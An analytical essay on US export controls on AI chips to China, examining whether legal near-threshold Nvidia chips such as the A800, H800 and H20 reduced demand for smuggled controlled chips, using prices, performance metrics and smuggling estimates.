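# Legal near-threshold AI chips and the demand for smuggled ones

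## How a legal weaker chip could change the demand for smuggled chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate the field, responded by making weaker models for Chinese customers that fell just under the limits, first the A800 and H800, then the H20, then several more. A *near-threshold chip* is a chip of this kind, designed so that exporters can sell it to China without a licence. A *controlled chip* exceeds the limit and needs a US licence for export to China.

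Many controlled chips have reached China despite export controls. Most of the lawbreaking in this *black market* happens when the chips are exported. Inside China it is legal to receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, adds that Chinese rules allow their import if the importer clears customs and pays the taxes. A Chinese company therefore faces little legal risk at home when it buys a smuggled chip, and can compare it with the legal one on price, performance and delivery, much as it would compare any two products.

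The effect of banning the weaker chips too depends on whether their legal sales reduced demand for smuggled stronger ones. If they did, the ban will remove less computing power than the sales figures suggest, because some of the lost customers will turn to smugglers. Otherwise, it will remove roughly the amount those figures suggest.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and using it takes billions of multiplications and additions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits this work because it does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia's AI chips are GPUs with fast memory and, in the data-centre versions, fast links to neighbouring chips. How much the GPU, memory and links each matter depends on the job.

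*Training* is the process of building the model. The developer runs a huge amount of text or other data through it, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the parameters to make them less wrong, and repeats. No single chip can do this for a large model in a reasonable time, so the developer splits the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Training therefore mostly needs fast arithmetic and fast links between chips.

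*Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user. The model writes its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the parameters out of memory again. Suppose the parameters fill 70 gigabytes and the chip can read 3,500 gigabytes a second. It then cannot produce more than 50 fragments a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. The reading speed, called *memory bandwidth*, is often the bottleneck. (Operators soften it by answering many users at once, so that one reading serves them all, and then arithmetic starts to count again.)

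The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, judged in *The H20 Problem* that the H20 was not particularly fast at training but was 20% faster at inference than the H100, a controlled chip. It also argued that inference had become part of building models, because developers now run models to generate synthetic training data and to have them attempt problems during reinforcement learning. If that is right, a chip marketed for inference can replace a controlled chip in more of a developer's work than its arithmetic speed would suggest.

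### Who sets the limits, and why chips appear just below them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the limits, decides on licences and enforces both. Its annual budget for export enforcement is small. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from CNAS, another Washington think tank, puts the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases at more than double that budget.

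Some of the bureau's restrictions apply to the product and some to the buyer. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the product limits of October 2022, which were based on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links in the A800 and H800, which made those chips legal. In October 2023 BIS switched to two other measures. *Total processing performance* (TPP) multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and one that does 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second both score 4,000, so a maker gains nothing by quoting a chip's speed in a different number format. *Performance density* divides TPP by the area of the chip's silicon die in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an 800-square-millimetre die has a density of 5. Wu's *H20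 Back in the Chinese Market* explains that BIS capped density because packing a lot of computing into a small area takes the most advanced manufacturing.

Without a licence, a chip just above the export threshold earns nothing in China, while one just below it can earn billions, so the most profitable design is just below the threshold. The designer can keep anything the rule doesn't limit at full strength. The 2023 measures didn't limit memory bandwidth, as the Institute for Progress pointed out, and the H20 had plenty of it.

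Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the new rules as a warning to chip designers: "don't even bother" building for China, because the rules will catch up. However, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records three new Nvidia chips for China in November 2023, a month after the rules came out. It also notes that Nvidia's American rival AMD built chips just below the thresholds, and that the Chinese memory maker Changxin Memory Technologies reportedly recalculated its chip's features to get under the 2022 controls. Companies' efforts to stay just under the limits seem to result more from the form of the rules than from any one company.

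The main Nvidia AI chips that China could legally buy were the A100 until October 2022, then the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and then the H20 until April 2025. From late summer 2025, they were the RTX Pro 6000D and a few licensed H20s, and in 2026 they were licensed H200s. The RTX PRO 5500 is on order for 2027.

"Legally buy" covers very different situations in that line. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that included that date, and it sold about $60 million worth under the licences that followed in August. The RTX Pro 6000D complied with US rules, but China's internet regulator effectively blacklisted it in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The H200 is a controlled chip rather than a near-threshold one. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry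 and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for it with case-by-case review. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first units reached China only in August 2026.

### The substitution effect

The *substitution effect*, also known as the pressure-valve effect, is the fall in demand for smuggled chips caused by the sale of a legal alternative. The idea is that some buyers want computing power rather than a particular chip, and will buy the legal one if it is good enough and available. If so, some of the legal chip's customers should turn to the black market when it is withdrawn and leave the black market when it returns.

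The *replacement ratio* measures this effect as the increase in smuggled purchases for each unit of legal sales that a ban removes. If a ban removes legal chips with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s, and smuggled purchases rise by the equivalent of 20,000, the ratio is 0.2. The customers who would have bought the other 80,000 instead buy Chinese chips, rent controlled chips in data centres abroad (*remote access*), or go without. Counting in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), based on 8-bit operations per second, allows different chips to be compared, though it understates the usefulness of a chip like the H20, whose strength is its memory.

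So there is no reason to expect a ratio near 1, even if every buyer cares only about computing. How far below 1 it falls depends partly on how good the other options are. BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025) reports that engineers at Chinese technology firms said Nvidia's chips outperformed domestic ones. That gap makes smuggling more attractive than it would be if buyers could get a strong Chinese chip.

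A legal chip can meet one of the two conditions, being good enough and being available, without meeting the other. The RTX Pro 6000D failed on quality. CGTN (2025), carrying a Reuters report, said that samples lagged behind the RTX 5090, a gaming chip that the United States bans for use in China. Grey-market sellers there offered the 5090 for less than half the legal card's price of about 50,000 yuan ($7,000). Few buyers will give up a smuggled chip for a legal one that is slower and costs more than twice as much. Supply was not the obstacle. CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025) reported that JPMorgan expected Nvidia's suppliers to make some 1.5 million of the cards in the second half of that year.

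A year later, the obstacle was availability. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that they planned to use mainly for inference. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that one source said Nvidia had told partners they might receive 5% to 10% of what they asked for. The orders are good evidence that very large buyers will take a chip well short of the best, at least once they stop hoping for something better. They are not evidence that the same companies would otherwise have bought from smugglers, which the claim also requires.

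### Why it might fail, or work backwards

Some buyers may be unable to buy legally. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and a separate list of military end users. Exporters need a licence to sell organisations on either list many goods that other Chinese customers can buy freely. A military laboratory on one of these lists would not benefit directly from legal H20 sales to other customers. If such buyers made up most of the black market, legal sales of any volume would barely reduce smuggling.

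This group is probably smaller than the talk of blacklists suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Entity List covers only the firms and subsidiaries it names. Some other designations do not stop a company from buying chips legally. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that BIS had approved sales of more than 879,000 AI chips to China out of 3.4 million requested. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which are among the biggest customers for computing in China and which the US Department of War designates as Chinese Military Companies.

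Other buyers can buy legally but need what only the top chip offers. This applies mainly to training, where slow arithmetic or slow links mean more chips, more electricity and more months. CNAS lists better performance, larger supply and more mature software as the reasons to smuggle US chips rather than use what Chinese laboratories can buy legally. In July 2025 DIGITIMES reported that demand for the B200, H100 and H200 remained robust although Washington had eased its restrictions on the H20. This is little evidence against the substitution effect, because H20 shipments had still not restarted in September, according to CGTN, and buyers were still waiting for the newly permitted chips.

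Legal sales could instead sustain the demand for smuggled chips. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, the company's software platform. Wu counts more than 4 million CUDA developers, describes the result as lock-in, and says Chinese customers wanted the H20 despite its limited computing power in part because their code already ran on it. Wu doesn't extend this argument to smuggling, but code written for a legal H20 also runs, with some adjustment, on a smuggled B200. A company that moved to Huawei's chips and rewrote its software for them would, after a few years, have less use for either Nvidia chip. On this view, each legal sale adds to later demand for smuggled chips, and the replacement ratio could even be negative over the long run.

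The mechanism is plausible, but its effect may be small. Chinese developers relied on CUDA before any near-threshold chip existed, and smuggled and rented Nvidia chips also keep them using it, so legal sales may add little to that reliance. The effect would also be slower than direct substitution, because a buyer who loses access to the H20 can contact a smuggler the same week, while abandoning CUDA takes years. Price movements in the months around a ban could therefore reveal substitution, but they could not confirm or rule out this slower effect.

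### What would count as evidence

Nobody has a good count of how many controlled chips smugglers delivered before and after a change in what was legal. That would be the obvious measure. CNAS's estimate for 2024 alone ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, because it extrapolates from known cases with a probabilistic model. Smuggling could double from one year to the next and both years' totals would fit within that range.

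Prices are easier to observe. The *black-market premium* is the price of a smuggled chip or server in China relative to its ordinary price in the United States. In mid-2025, for example, DIGITIMES reported a price of 3 to 3.5 million yuan for a rack of eight B200s in China, about 50% above the standard price. If legal chips reduce demand for smuggled ones, the premium should fall when legal chips become available and rise when they are withdrawn.

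A rise in the price of smuggled chips has two possible causes. A ban on the legal chip could send new customers to the smugglers, which would raise both the price and the number of chips sold. Customs officers could also seize more shipments, which would raise the price but reduce the number sold. Someone who sees only the price cannot tell these cases apart, and they often happen together. In February 2026, while Chinese firms were still waiting for their first H200s, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that the United States was stepping up its efforts against smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By November, black-market racks of the newer B300 had reached $2.8 million. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that price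 alongside shortages of both rented chips abroad and legal cards at home. The lack of legal cards may have pushed the price up, but so may the squeeze on rentals or tighter enforcement, and the price alone does not show how much each contributed.

Knowing who the buyers are can settle whether they are substituting smuggled chips for legal ones, which a price series cannot. If last month's H20 customers are buying smuggled servers this month, they are substituting one for the other, whatever happens to the price. If the buyers are listed military institutes, or laboratories assembling training clusters, a legal inference chip would never have satisfied them. Evidence about buyers comes from court cases, procurement records and reporters' interviews, and it is patchy.

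BIS takes a while to write its controls, and the Congressional Research Service observes that the delay can warn Chinese firms and give them time to stockpile. A company that stockpiles legal chips before a ban doesn't need smuggled ones when the ban starts, so low demand for smuggled chips in the first few months may only mean that the stockpile has not run out.

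## 2022 to 2023: the A800 and H800

For most of 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip almost as good as the ones the United States had banned, and smugglers seem to have brought in very few of the banned ones. The substitution effect predicts this, but so do a few other explanations, and the conditions for all of them held that year.

### A rule with two limits

In September 2022 the US government ordered Nvidia to stop exporting its two best chips, the A100 and the new H100, to China. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued a general rule that restricted a chip only if it reached two limits at once.

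One limit, on computing power, was 4,800 on the measure that the bureau later called total processing performance. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second just reaches it. The other limit, on communication, was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), adding up the traffic in both directions over all the chip's connections to other chips except memory.

A fast chip with slow links could therefore go to China without a licence. The bureau had reasons for this rule. It was worried about supercomputers, and slow links should hinder the training of large models most. Washington also wanted to avoid a shock that would make Chinese companies abandon American chips, according to *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023), a Reuters report published by LBCI.

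The limits fit the A100 closely. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives its speed as 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 624 by 8 bits gives 4,992, which is 4% over the computing limit. The A100's links ran at exactly the link limit of 600 GB/s. Nvidia could have made the A100 legal by slowing its arithmetic slightly, but the much faster H100 would have lost a large part of its computing power that way. Slowing the links made both chips legal. The change had to be permanent, because the rule also covered any chip that could be programmed to reach the link limit.

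| Chip | Link speed | Reaches the link limit (600 GB/s)? | Reaches the computing limit (4,800)? | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes (4,992) | Yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes (4,992) | No |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes | No |

Nvidia released the A800 in November 2022, a month after the export rule, and announced the H800 in March 2023. According to *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), the chips were the same as the A100 and H100 except for their lower interconnect bandwidth. The usual figure for the A800 is 400 GB/s, though Data Center Dynamics gives 300 GB/s.

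### How much worse the legal chips were

The usual estimate of the legal chips' performance penalty is 10 to 30 percent. In LBCI's report, industry experts expected the H800 to take 10 to 30 percent longer on some AI tasks than Nvidia's fastest US chips, and said it could double some costs. Naveen Rao, who ran a company that helped customers train models on limited hardware, put the slowdown of a whole system in the same range. CNAS in 2025 called the legal chips 10 to 30 percent "less computationally performant". These claims differ slightly, because a job that takes 30 percent longer runs at 77 percent of the speed, while a chip that is 30 percent slower takes 43 percent longer. The penalty applies only to work spread over many chips, so a job that fits on one chip is not slowed.

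Chinese buyers compared the H800 with their existing chips as well as with the H100. Tencent estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. Charlie Chai, an analyst in Shanghai, said AI companies there saw the handicap as small and manageable. One industry source described the pessimistic case as spending $20 million rather than $10 million on a training run, which would annoy Alibaba or Baidu but not stop them.

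The best demonstration of what the H800 could do came in December 2024, more than a year after its legal sales ended, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2024) described training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The main stage took less than two months. The full training used 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That price leaves out earlier research and trial runs. On standard tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of the time.

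Nvidia had slowed the connections between chips, a limit that good programming could work around. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, the fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. The parameters it needs for a given token may sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek arranged the work so that the chips kept computing while data was in transit, and wrote its own code for the traffic between servers. It also avoided a common way of splitting a model across chips that would have needed much more communication. Rao had predicted such workarounds in May 2023: "There are ways to get around all this algorithmically."

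The chips also relied on connections other than the reduced link. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek ran V3 and its successor R1 for users, also on H800s. It says that the H800s in one server used Nvidia's own link, while the servers communicated over a network at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. That network was far slower than even the reduced link, so the cut made little difference to traffic between servers.

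*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which used 30.84 million hours on the better H100, eleven times as many as V3 used on the H800, and did no better on tests. Unless DeepSeek's figures are wrong, as some people suspect, the difference must come mostly from the design of the model and the software rather than the chip. CNAS argues that better chips would have made DeepSeek's models better still, and quotes the company's founder as saying that chip bans, rather than money, were its problem. But V3 shows that a company could train a model close to the frontier on a couple of thousand chips that Nvidia had sold to China legally.

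### Five billion dollars of orders

Demand for the legal chips was high. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, for $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia GPUs for 2024 (carried by Malay Mail, 2023). The 2023 order works out at about $10,000 per A800, as does ByteDance's share of the 2024 orders, almost 70,000 A800s for about $700 million.

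Grunewald and Aird put the total at between 200,000 and 500,000 chips. For the high figure, they assume that all the orders were for A800s. For the low one, they assume that the 2024 money was spent on H800s, which implies a price of around $40,000 each.

The companies wanted to stockpile A800s partly because they thought the US government might ban them too, Data Center Dynamics reported. Nvidia played down the orders, telling Qian (2023), in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, that internet companies often order data-centre equipment many months in advance. Many of the chips may never have arrived. In October 2023 the US government ended sales of both models, and Lim (2023), in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, reported that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of Chinese orders. The H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months,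 according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Chinese companies had still acquired "hundreds of thousands" of A800s and H800s, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

Supply did not keep up with this demand. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, reported that prices in China had risen dramatically and that new orders for chips just under the limits would take over half a year to arrive. A May 2023 report cited by Grunewald and Aird put the price rise at 40%. A company that placed its first order that summer could expect its chips in early 2024. That was too long for a start-up with a few months of money, though the four giants could plan around it.

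### The market in Shenzhen

Most buyers of smuggled chips in 2023 were small customers. The best account is Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). Reuters reporters visited the Huaqiangbei electronics district in Shenzhen that June, where two vendors offered small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price, or a black-market premium of 100%. All ten vendors Reuters spoke to in Hong Kong and mainland China said they could easily get a few A100s, but only one could get H100s.

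The vendors described their customers as app developers, start-ups, researchers and gamers, and one said that local authorities bought from him too. Ivan Lau, who co-founded a Hong Kong start-up, wanted two to four A100s and had quotes of about $19,150 per card, with no warranty or support. An economics department at the Chinese University of Hong Kong had bought four for research. These purchases were tiny compared with the more than 30,000 A100s that the research firm TrendForce estimated a model like OpenAI's GPT would need. Tencent and Alibaba, meanwhile, were buying A800s and H800s.

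Some buyers had no legal alternative. CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) refers to reports that blacklisted organisations, including China's top nuclear weapons laboratory, were getting restricted chips through smuggling and cloud rental. Selling more A800s to Tencent would not have stopped their purchases.

Two estimates of how many controlled chips were smuggled into China in 2023 appeared that October. Grunewald and Aird guessed that the number was in the hundreds, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 5,000. Fist and Grunewald wrote "likely in the hundreds, but plausibly in the low thousands". Grunewald worked on both, so they amount to roughly one informed guess. Even 5,000 is small next to the 100,000 A800s that four companies expected that year, and a single DeepSeek cluster of 2,048 H800s probably had more chips than were smuggled in the whole year.

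### Did the legal chips keep smuggling small?

Grunewald and Aird wrote that a low number of smuggled chips made sense because Chinese customers could buy A800s and H800s, which were not much worse than the originals. They also guessed that most of the smuggling that did happen came from a general shortage of chips, and that there would have been almost none if there had been enough A800s and H800s for the whole Chinese market.

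Citing their low estimate as evidence that legal chips reduced smuggling would be circular, because the availability of legal chips was one of their reasons for thinking the number was low. The journalists' reports are better evidence because they describe what vendors sold and to whom, and don't depend on assumptions about why.

The prices in those reports support the guess about shortage. A start-up in mid-2023 paid about $20,000 for a smuggled A100, while ByteDance was paying about $10,000 for an A800 with the same arithmetic speed. The A100's only advantage was its faster links, which help a buyer with two to four cards very little, and it came without a warranty. The start-up most likely paid double because it could not get an A800 or could not wait for one. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since $10,000 was a bulk price for some of Nvidia's largest customers and a small company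 would probably have paid more. But it suggests that many of these buyers would have been content with the legal chip if they could have bought one.

This evidence is about small buyers, who made up the black market that reporters could see. The more important question is what Tencent, Alibaba and the others would have done without the A800 and H800. For these companies, the low level of smuggling has at least three other explanations.

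China already had many A100s. Grunewald and Aird cite two estimates for May 2023, one of 40,000 to 50,000 and one of 200,000, and think that most of the chips were imported legally before the ban. (CNAS's June 2023 article mentions the lower figure in the same sentence as smuggling, which could suggest that all of them were smuggled.) Gupta and colleagues describe how companies also stockpiled chips when they saw restrictions coming. A company with a large stock of A100s had less need of smugglers, whether or not it could buy A800s. The old stock also makes smuggled chips harder to count. CNAS points out that the A100s on sale in 2023 could have come from it, so some of the supposedly smuggled chips in Shenzhen may have entered China legally.

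In a way the stockpiles support the substitution effect, since they were also good chips that companies had bought legally. But some of the effect would then be due to A100s sold before October 2022, and a ban on near-threshold chips in 2023 would not have removed those.

Scarcity outside China could also explain why nine of the ten vendors had no H100s, even if demand for smuggled ones was high. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply everywhere in 2023, and the H100 had only been on the market since March, according to Reuters. The vendors told Reuters that they relied partly on excess stock from large American orders, and there cannot have been much excess of a chip that American companies were waiting to buy. The high price of A100s fits this explanation as well as it fits a shortage of A800s.

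The third is that the smuggling business was new. The ban was less than a year old when Reuters visited Shenzhen, and the boom in demand that followed ChatGPT was even more recent. CNAS thought in October 2023 that independent entrepreneurs were doing most of the smuggling, rather than sophisticated networks with state backing. An entrepreneur who can find four A100s for a university cannot find 10,000 for Alibaba. Smugglers need time to build up suppliers, customers and trust, and the legal chips may go on sale and be banned before they have done so.

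I would expect all three to have mattered, and nothing in the 2023 record separates their effects from that of the legal chips.

The size of the legal sales still allows a rough calculation. The A800 and A100 do arithmetic at the same speed, so they can be compared one for one. Suppose the government had banned the A800 from the start and the four companies had lost their 100,000 chips for 2023. A replacement ratio of 0.01 would have meant 1,000 extra smuggled chips, which would have at least doubled that year's smuggling if the true figure was in the hundreds. A ratio of 0.1 would have meant 10,000, twice the upper end of Grunewald and Aird's range.

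So the legal chips could easily have kept smuggling small even if almost none of their buyers would have turned to smugglers without them. In that case, a ban on the A800 would have multiplied smuggling but still removed about 99% of the computing power it targeted. The low smuggling of 2023 fits ratios of 0.01 and 0.1 equally well, and these have very different implications for a ban.

The ratio probably could not have been much higher that year, regardless of demand, because vendors who dealt in handfuls of cards could not have delivered tens of thousands. That limit had lifted by 2024, the first full year without the A800 and H800, for which CNAS's median estimate is about 140,000 smuggled chips.

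## 2023 to early 2025: the H20 and the growth of smuggling

After the A800 and H800 were banned, the best AI chip that Chinese companies could legally buy was the H20, which does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H800's speed. Smuggling grew from hundreds or low thousands of chips in 2023 to perhaps 140,000 in 2024, which is consistent with buyers turning to smugglers when the legal chip gets worse. But Nvidia also shipped about a million H20s in 2024, so many buyers accepted the weaker chip, and other conditions also helped smugglers that year.

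### The limits of October 2023

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed that the chips Nvidia had fitted with slower links for China could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS therefore dropped the link limit and looked only at computing power. Its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November.

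CSET thinks officials wanted to cut the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600, because a Chinese company could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. But a flat limit of 1,600 would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which the government did not want to control. So the bureau applied the lower limits only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, and made them depend on performance density (TPP divided by die area). An old chip needs more silicon than a new one to reach the same TPP, so its density is lower and can fall below the limits.

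| TPP of a data-centre chip | Performance density at which it can go to China without a licence |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | None |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Below 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Below 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | Any |

A chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, needs an ordinary licence, which the bureau would usually refuse for China. For a chip between those levels and the ones in the table, the exporter has to apply for an expedited licence at least 25 days before shipping, and in late 2023 the standard for granting one was unknown. The bureau said it added this lower tier because some chips under the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily.

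The bureau also blocked some obvious workarounds. It adds up the performance of all the chips on a circuit board, so a maker cannot avoid the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several weak ones. It leaves memory out of the die area, so adding memory does not lower the performance density.

The same rule was meant to make smuggling harder. It extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, partly because the bureau feared that controlled chips would reach China through them. It also extended the controls to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. Chinese companies could still rent controlled chips from foreign cloud providers.

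### How the H20 fits

Patel, Nishball and Xie admitted in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023) that they had expected the new rule to close every loophole. But by 9 November, about three weeks after the rule came out, Nvidia had samples of three chips that complied with it, the most powerful of which was the H20.

The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. (The 8-bit figure, 296 trillion operations a second, gives the same TPP.) At that TPP, the chip's performance density has to stay below 3.2. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts it at 2.9, which implies a die of a little over 800 square millimetres.

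Nvidia made the H20 by cutting the performance of the H100's die. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), so its TPP is about 15,800 and its density about 19. Cutting 85% of the arithmetic performance lowered both numbers together, because the bureau counts the whole area of the die, including unused parts.

The TPP limit, rather than the density limit, stopped Nvidia from making the H20 faster. A chip with the H20's die size could reach a TPP of about 2,600 before its density reached 3.2. But at a TPP of 2,400 the permitted density falls from 3.2 to 1.6, so a slightly faster H20 would have needed a die nearly twice as large.

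The new rule did not limit link speed or memory bandwidth. The H20's links are as fast as the H100's, at 900 GB/s, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations*. Its memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes a second (TB/s). Guru3D gives 3.6 TB/s for the H100, though IFP's figures for the closely related H200 imply about 3.4. If the lower figure is right, the H20 has about 18% more memory bandwidth than the H100, with only 15% of its arithmetic performance. The extra bandwidth roughly accounts for the H20's 20% lead in inference.

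That advantage depends on how many users the chip serves at once. Suppose each model parameter takes up one byte. For every byte the chip reads, it does two operations per user, a multiplication and an addition. In the time it takes to read one byte, the H20 can do 74 operations, enough for 37 users, and the H100 can do about 580, enough for 290. With fewer than 37 users, memory speed limits both chips, and the H20 is faster. With more than about 44, the H20 is limited by its arithmetic speed, and the H100 is faster.

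In real systems, the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, which extends the H20's advantage to larger groups of users. But the model has to process the user's prompt before it can answer, and IFP explains that the speed of this stage usually depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. The H20 is therefore poor at jobs with long prompts and short answers, such as summarising a long document.

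### What a buyer got for the money

In May 2024, distributors in China were selling the H20 for around 100,000 yuan and eight-chip H20 servers for 1.1 to 1.3 million yuan, according to *Exclusive-Nvidia cuts China prices in Huawei chip fight, sources say* (Potkin, 2024). The 100,000 yuan price was equivalent to $13,805, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* (2024). At that rate, the midpoint of the server price range is about $20,700 per chip.

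The best evidence on the price of smuggled chips is an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, reported by The Information and cited by CNAS. The order was for servers, so the fair comparison is with the H20's server price.

| | Legal H20 | Smuggled H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip, bought in a server | $20,700 | $50,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
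| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s |
| Operations per second, per dollar | 14 billion | 40 billion |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 193 MB/s | 68 MB/s |

For training models, a smuggled chip was about 2.8 times as good value as the legal H20, even at well over twice the price. The H20 had about the same advantage for running a chatbot with modest numbers of users per chip.

Chips rarely run at their peak speed. CNAS assumes that in training the H100 reaches 40% of its peak and the H20 reaches 60%, because a chip that computes more slowly spends less time waiting for data. For inference, it assumes 12% for the H100 and 80% for the H20. Under these assumptions, the H100 is about 4.5 times as fast as the H20 in training, and the two are equally fast in inference. Per dollar, the smuggled H100 is then 1.8 times as fast in training, and the H20 is 2.4 times as fast in inference.

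Under the same assumptions, the H20 would be better value for training only if the smuggled H100 cost more than about $92,000. The H100 would be better value for inference only if it cost less than about $21,000, which is below its ordinary price. The smuggled H100 cost $50,000, so even a large change in its price would not have changed which chip was better value for a buyer who did only training or only inference. Most of the substitution between the two chips therefore had to come from companies that did both and could shift some of their work from one chip to the other.

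The $50,000 price comes from a single order, and other smuggled chips may have been cheaper. CNAS found a median price of 1.3 times the list price across reported cases, and its estimate of smugglers' profits implies a price of about $39,000 a chip. At that price, a smuggled chip is still the better buy for arithmetic, with 2.4 times as much per dollar as an H20 bought singly for $13,805, while the H20 still wins on memory bandwidth, with 3.3 times as much per dollar.

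Some companies did train on the H20. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent had used it for Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, which performed about as well as the best open models of the time on several tests. Tencent spread the model and its training data structures over many chips, and the H20's larger memory (96 gigabytes, against the H100's usual 80) let each chip hold more. But on CNAS's assumptions, a company would need about 10,700 H20s to match the training speed of that order of 2,400 H100s. Supplying that many for one data centre might also break US law, because a separate rule bans exporting even permitted chips for use in a Chinese supercomputer. The Institute for Progress calculates that this rule covers any data centre with more than about 2,700 H20s, and thinks Tencent probably exceeded that.

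### From glut to shortage

The H20 sold badly at first. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* quotes a source as saying distributors were offering an eight-chip server for 1.4 million yuan before the wider release. By May 2024, a month after the chip became widely available, Potkin found the price had fallen to between 1.1 and 1.3 million yuan. Three people in the supply chain said H20s were abundant, and some sellers had priced them more than 10% below Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910B. Beijing had told companies to buy Chinese chips, although two of the three said this pressure had eased. In six months of public procurement records, Reuters found five state-linked buyers interested in the H20 and more than a dozen interested in the 910B.

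An inference customer who lost access to the H20 could have bought a server of eight Huawei 910Bs for 1.3 to 1.5 million yuan, roughly half the price of eight smuggled H100s. Potkin's sources said that the 910B beat the H20 on some important measures. As long as Huawei could deliver, such a customer had little reason to buy from a smuggler, so the 910B affects the replacement ratio.

Sales picked up later in the year. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion (Mo, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*). That is well above a count of purchases from late 2024, according to heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek*, so the true number may be lower.

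Then DeepSeek's models made inference much more popular in China. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had sharply increased their H20 orders. In March the server maker H3C warned its customers of a shortage. There had been a glut of H20s less than a year earlier, and neither the chip nor the export limits had changed since.

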